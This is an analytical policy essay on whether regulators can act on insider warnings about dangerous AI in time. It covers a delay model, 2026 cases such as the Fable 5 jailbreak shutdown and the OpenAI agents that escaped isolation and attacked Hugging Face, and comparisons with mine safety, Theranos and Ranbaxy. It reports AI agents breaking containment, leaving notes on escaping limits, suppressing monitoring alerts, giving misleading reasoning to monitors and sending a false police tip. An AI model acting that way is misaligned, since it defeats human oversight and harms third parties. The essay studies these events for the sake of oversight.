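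Developers can also release a model gradually, which leaves time to act after the first customers have it. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to the other approved customers over the following weeks. A warning on the first day could still have kept the model from those other customers, though not from the first group.

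Almost any official procedure is too slow once an agent is acting outside its limits, but the developer can act much faster. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing tasks its models run internally and lets the company stop them quickly. An authority's best option would often be to call someone who can use such a system.

Stopping models in this way delays a company's work, but the company can recover. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company lost 11 days of work on those models and could then resume. If the model had copied its own weights to a computer outside OpenAI's control, no pause would have deleted the copy.

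Unauthorised use of a model is easier to reverse than theft of its weights. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. If they could only send requests to Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could shut them out, but that would not stop them from using a copy of the weights if they had made one. Police might seize one copy, but it would be very hard to show that no others existed.

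Even a successful order against one company may only delay the day when anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That figure combines many skills, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

Four months can still be very useful if people spend them on defence. Partners in Anthropic's limited release used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. A company can often repair a software flaw in days. Four months would be much less useful against a model that helps people make a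 new pathogen, because a vaccine normally takes longer than that to develop, produce and distribute.

### The timing condition

For an official order to prevent an irreversible harm, the delays must add up to less than the time available:

reporting + sorting + investigating + ordering + complying < time until the harm

The time before harm can occur and the time needed to prevent it are both counted from the day an insider notices the danger. In the fast European version of the engineer's case, she took 10 days to write, the office took 2 to read her letter and 7 to confirm the gap, and the order took another 3. If the company complied the same day, the total would be 22 days, and the release was due on day 30. If she had waited until day 19 to write, officials working at the same speed would have finished on day 31, a day after the release.

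Some steps can overlap or come in a different order. If the office could issue an interim order before investigating, the seven days of checking would no longer delay the order, and the model would stop on day 15. Officials would be more likely to act in time but also more likely to be wrong.

The right-hand side is harder to fill in because the engineer knows the release date but not the day when someone will first misuse the model. If she were worried that the model might escape during internal use, the harm could come before she finished her letter. In such cases an authority can only work with probabilities.

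### A worked example

Suppose harm has the same chance of happening each day, about 2%, until it happens, so that it takes 50 days on average. If it takes T days from noticing the danger to stopping it, the chance of stopping it before harm occurs is exp(−T/50). The 50 days is illustrative, not an estimate of how soon an AI disaster will happen.

Speed matters only if an insider reports the danger, officials believe the report, and they then act on it. If each of these has a 50% chance (again, purely for illustration) and the chances are independent, all three happen 12.5% of the time. The table uses delays of 3 and 126 days, from the AI cases of 2026, and 90 days, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short inquiries.

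| Total delay | Chance that the stop would come before the harm | Chance of prevention, with the three 50% steps | Chance of prevention, if harm is also impossible for the first 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 94% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 90 days | 17% | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| 126 days | 8% | 1.0% | 7.4% |

An authority that can act in three days would gain little from acting faster. Cutting the delay to zero would raise the chance of prevention only from 11.8% to 12.5%. The chance would double to about 24% if every danger led to a report, if officials believed every report, or if they acted on every report they believed.

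Time matters much more for a slow authority. Cutting the delay from 126 days to 3 makes prevention almost 12 times as likely. If the harm took an average of 100 days to arrive instead of 50, the chance that a 126-day process finishes in time would rise from 8% to 28%.

In the same example, turning one of the 50% chances into a certainty helps as much as cutting the delay by 35 days. An extra month of investigation would therefore barely be worthwhile if it made officials certain to believe a true report that they would otherwise dismiss half the time. With a runaway agent and an average of two days until harm, the same improvement would justify a delay of only a day and a half.

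The assumption that matters most for a slow authority is that harm can happen from the first day. In the last column, harm is instead impossible for the first 100 days, perhaps because the developer is still training the model, and then arrives at the same rate as before. With the same 126-day delay, prevention becomes about seven times as likely.

If the first 100 days are safe, a 90-day process always finishes before the harm. This is only partly because the harm now takes 150 days on average. If harm could come on any day from the start but still took 150 days on average, the process would finish first in only 55% of cases. An authority therefore needs to know when the danger can begin as well as how likely it is.

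Like the eight steps of the full chain, the three 50% chances probably aren't independent. If they were perfectly linked, so that one strong piece of evidence settled all three, the combined chance would be 50% instead of 12.5%. The example also counts every stop as a success, although a company might comply badly.

### Why a warning can still come early

Many dangers look more like the last column of the table, because insiders can see them long before anything irreversible happens. So the release of a new model every 56 days doesn't mean regulators will always be too late.

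A thief might copy a model's weights in hours, but the weak security that makes the theft possible may have existed for months. Attack Surface AI notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. A security engineer can report such a weakness without predicting when a theft will happen, and her company can act before the model exists. Anthropic, for example, delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen its security.

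The same is true of faults in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's staff saw the long-running model misbehave while its use was still limited and closely monitored, so an outside authority could have had weeks or months to ask what the company would fix before a release. The employees who spoke to Axios were worried partly about training methods, which would affect models that the companies haven't trained yet. A warning about training methods still applies after a new release, and may be easier to check if the same fault appears again.

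Some dangers arrive without warning. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures that appeared only when staff used the model for long tasks. Some advanced models reportedly leave out parts of their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. If that becomes common, insiders will have less warning to pass on.

Early warnings are harder to prove. An employee who reports in January that a model's weights are poorly secured gives an authority much more time than one who reports their theft in June, but she can show only that a theft is possible. The company can answer that nothing has happened. A court that wants evidence of likely harm may agree with the company, and the weights may be stolen before she has better evidence.

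## What happened in 2026 when authorities learned of dangerous AI behaviour?

Some officials can stop a model without going to court, where a judge may want evidence of likely harm first. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model about a day after senior officials heard of a weakness in its safeguards, although nobody had publicly shown that the weakness was dangerous. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers. OpenAI admitted this about a week later, but California didn't sue until mid-November.

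### Claude Fable 5: offline in about a day

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

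Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the jailbreak when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models.

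At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
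| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Anthropic has switched off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
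| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The directive was an export control, so it barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to block access for everyone.

Officials had little evidence of their own to show Anthropic. In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They may have had other, undisclosed reasons. Nolan mentions a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already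 used the jailbreak, but nobody has published the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### Was the weakness dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Several less capable models also found the vulnerabilities that Fable had.

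Fable's safeguards were supposed to block something that weaker models do freely because Anthropic gave Fable a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got Fable to do routine defensive work at the outer edge of this margin, but didn't unlock the dangerous abilities that the margin protects.

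Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion.

According to Nolan, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

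The government's case was stronger than Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Amazon found a gap in them within two days of the launch. Even if that gap exposed nothing harmful, officials could reasonably worry about the next one. But they reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build those.

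Politics may also have made officials readier to act. The administration had already fought Anthropic over military uses of its models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Before Fable's release, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls, partly because Anthropic had extended access to its earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Anthropic released Fable before the government's new voluntary review process was ready. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. Still, Jassy's warning reached people who were already worried about Anthropic and this family of models. A warning about another developer might not have led to an order the next day.

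### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks proactively, according to DW. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a phrase that could cover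 much more than one jailbreak.

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily other people could discover it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's own test results. But a developer has an interest in low scores for its own product, so a regulator would want someone else to do the scoring.

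The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the technical question, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom it gave the report. If the company is right, the order prevented very little. The order also cut off a product that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. According to one British MP, hospitals in the UK were among those that lost access. If officials were right to fear a more serious jailbreak, the suspension allowed 18 days to strengthen the safeguards before anyone found it.

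In terms of the engineer's timetable, officials issued what amounted to an interim order and did most of the checking afterwards. This cut the time from warning to shutdown to about a day, but it is also why they may have stopped the wrong thing.

### The Hugging Face break-in: 126 days to a lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents powered by two of its models could hack. It had removed the usual filters for the test and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped through a software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to California's complaint as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

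Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the FBI before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter to the company from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

| Date | What happened |
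|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena; the FTC confirms that it has been investigating AI companies since the summer |
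| Mid-October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The letter that the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, sent to OpenAI on 3 August was the first of these official steps that aimed to stop an activity. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. They had no court order, and the letter relied on public reporting and on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts.

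Some of that reporting described warning signs from before the attack. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal limits. Some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected. People familiar with the company's training practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. An authority that had learned this in June could at least have asked who was monitoring the agents.

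California served its subpoena 79 days after the attack ended. An OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to giving the state information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the correspondence, but the state evidently felt that it still didn't have what it needed 47 days after the subpoena.

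The FTC has similar powers. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material, and reportedly plans to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These demands for information didn't require either company to stop a test or withdraw a model.

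### What California wants the court to do

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tests its models and of running tests it couldn't contain. The state says OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and nobody has independently confirmed them all.

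California wants the court to order OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI would also have to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, less than SB 53 allows for a single breach. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as one for each person misled, so the total could be far higher.

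OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman pointed to its technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including one from October about internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. This gives developers an incentive to publish less about their failures, since states can quote what they publish in court.

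The suit is partly about prevention, since better-contained tests could stop another escape. But the court had made no finding when the state filed it, and press accounts mention no request for an emergency order. The 126 days are therefore the time California took to ask for a change, and a binding order would take longer.

Around the time of California's subpoena, Florida's attorney general sought a quicker remedy, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and vulnerable adults, so those cases wouldn't make OpenAI's tests safer.

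### What OpenAI paused and released meanwhile

OpenAI imposed several pauses on itself during those months. It restricted access to the research model involved in the attack, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI itself also decided on the pause from 20 September to 1 October and chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

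OpenAI released new models in the same period. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, before California served its subpoena. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued.

The investigations may have made OpenAI more willing to pause, but the company decided when to stop and when to start again. Its own staff found the network breach that led to the September pause, so it could act on information that no authority had. To respond nearly as quickly, a regulator would have needed a report from the company or one of those staff.

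### Four smaller cases

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for extra protection against deceptive or sabotaging behaviour in such models. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the protection was necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes.

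OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's published promise meant, so the missing safeguard did not give the state an easy case. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project was working from outside OpenAI. An insider might have helped by showing how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the promise before the release.

California moved much faster against xAI, whose Grok model was being used to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. On 16 January, two days after announcing an investigation, Attorney General Bonta sent the company a cease-and-desist letter that gave it five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. News reports had drawn attention to the images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).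 The images were already circulating and specific laws forbade them, so Bonta did not need an expert to judge whether harm was likely. He would still have had to go to court to enforce the letter's demands.

California's complaint also alleges, according to International Business Times UK, that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The Attorney General's office also refers to government databases that held sensitive health information. According to the state, OpenAI and third parties identified these incidents later. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations since the Hugging Face attack in July. If the Australian agencies were among them, they heard about the June access at least 11 days after it happened, and perhaps much later. Prompt notice might have led someone to question OpenAI's containment before that attack.

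Gold reports that in October a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The incident prompted the federal AI task force to demand incident reports, though the demand had no legal force of its own. The same month, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget. The applications and the tip both went directly to authorities, who could therefore notice the behaviour without an insider's help, but only after it had happened.

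### Why the responses differed

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Official response | Time to that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Amazon and at least five other companies | Binding export controls | About a day after Jassy's call |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Letter from 15 states, then California's suit | 21 days and 126 days after the attack ended |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | No confirmed action when the allegation became public | – |
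| Grok images | News reports | Cease-and-desist letter | 2 days after California announced its investigation |
| Australian government data | OpenAI or third parties | Part of California's suit | At least 4½ months after the access |
| Visa applications | Not clear who noticed first; Anthropic admitted it | Demand without legal force | Within days of the disclosure |

Officials stopped Fable quickly although nobody had shown that the jailbreak had hurt anyone, so visible harm can't explain their speed. The Hugging Face attack had a known victim and a developer that admitted responsibility, but the official response still took months. Harm did help California act against xAI, but mainly because existing law described that harm precisely.

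The Commerce Department responded fastest but did not have the strongest proof. It acted on another company's report and examined the evidence afterwards. California investigated before it sued because it would have to prove its case to a judge. Besides showing that the attack happened, it had to connect OpenAI's testing methods and public statements to violations of state law, and OpenAI held much of the evidence.

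The officials' powers explain more of the difference. Lutnick could issue a binding directive himself, while Bonta had to ask a court. Anthropic could also obey simply by switching off a product that ran on servers it controlled or rented. When the states wrote to OpenAI, the July attack had been over for three weeks, so they could only try to prevent another one, which meant changing how the company ran its experiments.

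The Commerce Department had the same powers in July as in June, but it issued no comparable public order against OpenAI. Export controls were poorly suited to an escaped test agent, but they didn't suit Fable very well either. A lawyer at LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". So political will must have mattered too. Senior officials already distrusted Anthropic and worried about Mythos, whereas President Trump opposed slowing AI development in general. California had plenty of political will, since Bonta called AI safety a top priority in September, but it had no power it could use quickly.

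In these cases, officials stopped a model quickly only when they could do so without going to a judge and strongly wanted to. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since all six became public, which excludes any case where an authority privately persuaded a company to fix a danger.

### Where were the employees?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI developer's employee's report to an authority led to the official action in any of these six cases. Amazon reported a hazard in another company's product, the Midas Project was an outside critic, and Hugging Face was a victim, so none of them was a worker making a protected disclosure.

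Employees may have secretly helped the authorities, who have good reasons to keep a source's identity confidential. A subpoena can contain a question that only an insider would have thought to suggest. When California sued, Bonta's office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). It had made a similar appeal when it announced the subpoena.

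People familiar with OpenAI's work talked to journalists, and the 15 attorneys general quoted their statements. The information reached the authorities within weeks of the attack, but too late to prevent it. SB 53's list of recipients for disclosures includes the Attorney General but not the press.

Jassy could speak to a cabinet member on the day he raised the problem, which few insiders can do. An Anthropic engineer who had found the same jailbreak could have written to the Attorney General with legal protection, then waited for someone to read the letter. She might have got a faster result by telling a contact at Amazon, but SB 53 wouldn't have protected her for that.

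## Have insiders' warnings let regulators stop harm in other industries?

If any miner in the United States reports that a mine roof is about to fall, the law requires the government to inspect it quickly, and the inspector can clear the area without asking a judge. Regulators of blood tests, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors have also had strong powers, but insiders' warnings reached them late or not at all, and they sometimes hesitated to act on what they knew.

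### Mines: a report that obliges someone to look

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, oversees about 950 coal mines and 11,800 other mines. Section 103(g) of the Mine Act (*30 USC 813*) gives miners "a right to obtain an immediate inspection". The miners' representative, or any miner if there is no representative, can request one if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the mine is breaking a safety rule or that an imminent danger exists. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed.

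A miner's formal request for an inspection must be in writing and signed. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) removes the miner's name before giving the company a copy. MSHA also accepts anonymous calls and emails, according to its *Supporting Statement for Hazardous Conditions Complaints* (2026). If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the miner who made a formal request gets a written notice and can ask for a review, according to MSHA's guidance.

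Miners can also help with the search, because Title 30 of the U.S. Code lets their representative accompany the inspector around the mine. An AI engineer with a similar right could show an investigator the exact model version that worried her, although she would have to give up her anonymity.

Section 107(a), quoted in the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *MSHA 107(a) Orders Issued* (2021), gives inspectors the power to stop work. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the company to withdraw people from the affected area and keep them out until an inspector decides that the danger is gone. The inspector doesn't have to find a broken rule first.

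These orders can be short. Price's *Coal dust scare at Peabody mine* describes one that an inspector issued because coal dust had built up near "hot work" in a crusher building. The company said that it fixed the problem and that the order ended within five hours. A company has much less reason to fight an order it can end by clearing away dust than one that holds back a product for months.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) received 2,249 hazard complaints in 2024, about 26% more than its previous annual estimate. It publishes a list of imminent-danger orders going back to July 2010, but its yearly statistics don't count them separately. The nearest figure in *MSHA (By the Numbers FY 1978-2025)* is 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions" in fiscal year 2025, a broader category that made up about 2% of all citations and orders. Neither figure measures how many orders began with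 a miner's complaint.

### From days to minutes

Coal miners with a legal right to an immediate inspection didn't always get one. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Coal Mine Hazardous Condition Complaint Process Should Be Strengthened* (2006) examined complaints from January 2005 to March 2006. Of the complaints miners sent to MSHA headquarters, 14% took at least two days to reach a district office. An estimated 32% then waited two more days or longer for an inspection to begin, compared with an estimated 15% of complaints that went straight to a district.

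The auditors wanted the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to set a time limit for starting inspections of imminent dangers. MSHA refused, arguing that "as soon as possible" was clear enough.

Ten years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How It Responds to and Tracks Hazardous Condition Complaints* (2016) found much shorter delays. The auditors checked all 165 imminent-danger complaints MSHA logged between January 2012 and February 2015. District offices that contacted the mine directly took 40 minutes on average, and one district that went through a field office first took 47 minutes. These averages exclude four cases that took far longer, including one that took 45 hours.

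A phone call to the mine lets the company move people out of danger before an inspector arrives. For complaints of all kinds, 81% of inspections began within five days and 92% within ten.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has since adopted a target of starting investigations of formal imminent-danger complaints within one day. According to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it met that target every time in fiscal year 2025 and finished all of those investigations within 30 days. The agency reported these figures itself in a request for funding, so they deserve some caution.

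Inspectors issued no citation or order for 38 of the 84 formal complaints whose results the 2016 audit lists, or for 58 of the 88 informal ones. Some complaints were too vague to check easily, such as one caller's suggestion that MSHA "bring about five or six inspectors and you will see for yourself". When the auditors made 12 test calls with deliberately vague complaints, call-centre staff asked no follow-up questions on ten of them.

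MSHA can afford to look into so many complaints because an inspection that finds nothing costs little. The agency estimates that processing a complaint takes an average of four hours of staff time, and that processing all of them costs about $700,000 a year. The mine can usually keep working unless the inspector finds a danger. Testing an unreleased AI model would cost far more per report, but an AI regulator would also receive far fewer reports.

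### A fire at MC#1, and silence at Upper Big Branch

At the MC#1 coal mine in Illinois, MSHA ordered an evacuation less than a day after receiving an anonymous tip. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Four Managers and Supervisors of Illinois Mine Indicted for Failing to Evacuate* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. On the afternoon of 13 August 2021, workers cutting steel beams started a fire underground. Managers allegedly kept miners underground for all or part of three shifts while they tried to put it out. Two of the managers allegedly signed records stating there was no hazard.

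MSHA received the tip on the morning of 14 August. Inspectors confirmed the fire and ordered the evacuation that afternoon. By then, a manager had already sent the hourly workers out of the mine by pretending a conveyor belt had broken. The order therefore protected fewer people than it would have if someone had called the evening before.

The managers also allegedly disobeyed the order. Prosecutors say conspirators went back underground twice and tried to fool the gas detectors so that MSHA would let mining resume. One former mine manager has pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The other four were indicted in August 2026, and the charges against them are still allegations. The evacuation order took hours, but the indictment came almost five years later.

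Miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia had the same right to an inspection, but they were afraid to use it. An explosion there killed 29 people on 5 April 2010. MSHA's investigators concluded that managers had intimidated the workforce, and that nobody had made a whistleblower disclosure to the agency in the previous four years. Inspectors had found many violations themselves and repeatedly ordered miners out of parts of the mine, but each time the company fixed the immediate problem and carried on.

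MSHA then began surprise inspections of mines with poor records, choosing them partly because of frequent hazard complaints. Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations* reports that inspectors issued about 200 withdrawal orders at 111 mines between that April and August. Complaints can help a regulator decide where to look even when no single complaint proves much. But a mine where everyone is too frightened to complain would look safe if judged by its complaints.

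### Theranos: inspectors in three days, sanctions in 292

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung left her job in its laboratory in April 2014, after managers dismissed her concerns about unreliable results. That spring her colleague Tyler Shultz had complained under a false name to New York's laboratory regulator, but no public action followed. That autumn, Theranos results wrongly suggested that a pregnant woman in Arizona was having a miscarriage.

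On 19 September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. CMS inspectors arrived on 22 September. They were also doing a routine review to renew the laboratory's certificate, so her letter may not have been the only reason for the visit, but the inspectors knew from it which problems to look for.

On 25 January 2016, 128 days after the letter, CMS told Theranos that faults in its blood testing put patients in "immediate jeopardy". It gave the company a chance to correct them. On 7 July, 292 days after the letter, CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos appealed, then closed its laboratories that October.

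Theranos had been testing the public for two years before Cheung wrote her letter. Arizona's attorney general later said the company had sold about 1.5 million tests to some 176,000 people in that state alone. Theranos said it had stopped using its Edison machines, the devices that made it famous, in June 2015, so Cheung's letter came too late to keep patients from getting Edison results. The harm that the inspection stopped came mostly from a badly run laboratory that was still testing patients on ordinary equipment.

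Theranos also voided all its Edison results from 2014 and 2015 and sent out tens of thousands of corrected reports. This helped some earlier patients, because their doctors could repeat a test before relying on a wrong result again.

The regulator shares the credit with the *Wall Street Journal*, which published its first exposé in October 2015, with Cheung among its sources. The pharmacy chain Walgreens then halted its plans to open more Theranos testing centres in its stores. If Walgreens had gone ahead, many more people would have received unreliable results. Holmes went to prison for defrauding investors, but the jury acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

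### Ranbaxy: three years to stop the shipments

Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company, made cheap generic medicines for the United States and many poorer countries. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, investigated the company's records for his boss and found that staff had invented test results for drugs. His boss presented the findings to board members that October. Both men later left, and in August 2005 Thakur began writing to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name.

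FDA inspectors visited one of the factories in February 2006. The agency sent Ranbaxy a warning letter that June and held up approval of new drugs from the plant, but the company could keep selling its existing drugs. Federal agents searched its New Jersey offices in February 2007. On 16 September 2008, about three years after Thakur's first message, the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy factories. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges on 13 May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in all.

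The FDA was delayed by the difficulty of getting evidence, not by a lack of legal power. It can refuse a drug at the border if the drug merely "appears" to break the rules, without first winning a court case. But the factories it was investigating were in India, where it usually gave companies notice of an inspection, and staff had falsified the records it would normally check. Thakur could explain how the fraud worked, but the FDA still wanted proof that it could use against particular factories and products.

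An AI regulator could easily have the same difficulty. If an insider claims that a developer has falsified its safety evaluations, asking the company for more evaluations won't show whether the claim is true.

The import ban kept later shipments out, but Ranbaxy admitted selling substandard batches made in 2005 and 2006. Some of those pills reached patients after the FDA had heard from Thakur. Nobody has established how many people they harmed. The FDA said in 2008 that it had no evidence of injury, but doctors rarely suspect a defective pill when a treatment fails, so such harm could easily go unnoticed.

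The FDA also exempted Ranbaxy's capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, from the ban, because no other company supplied them to the United States. It judged that a shortage would do more harm than the risk of a bad batch, so it let the capsules in under extra supervision. A regulator could face a similar choice over an AI model that hospitals rely on.

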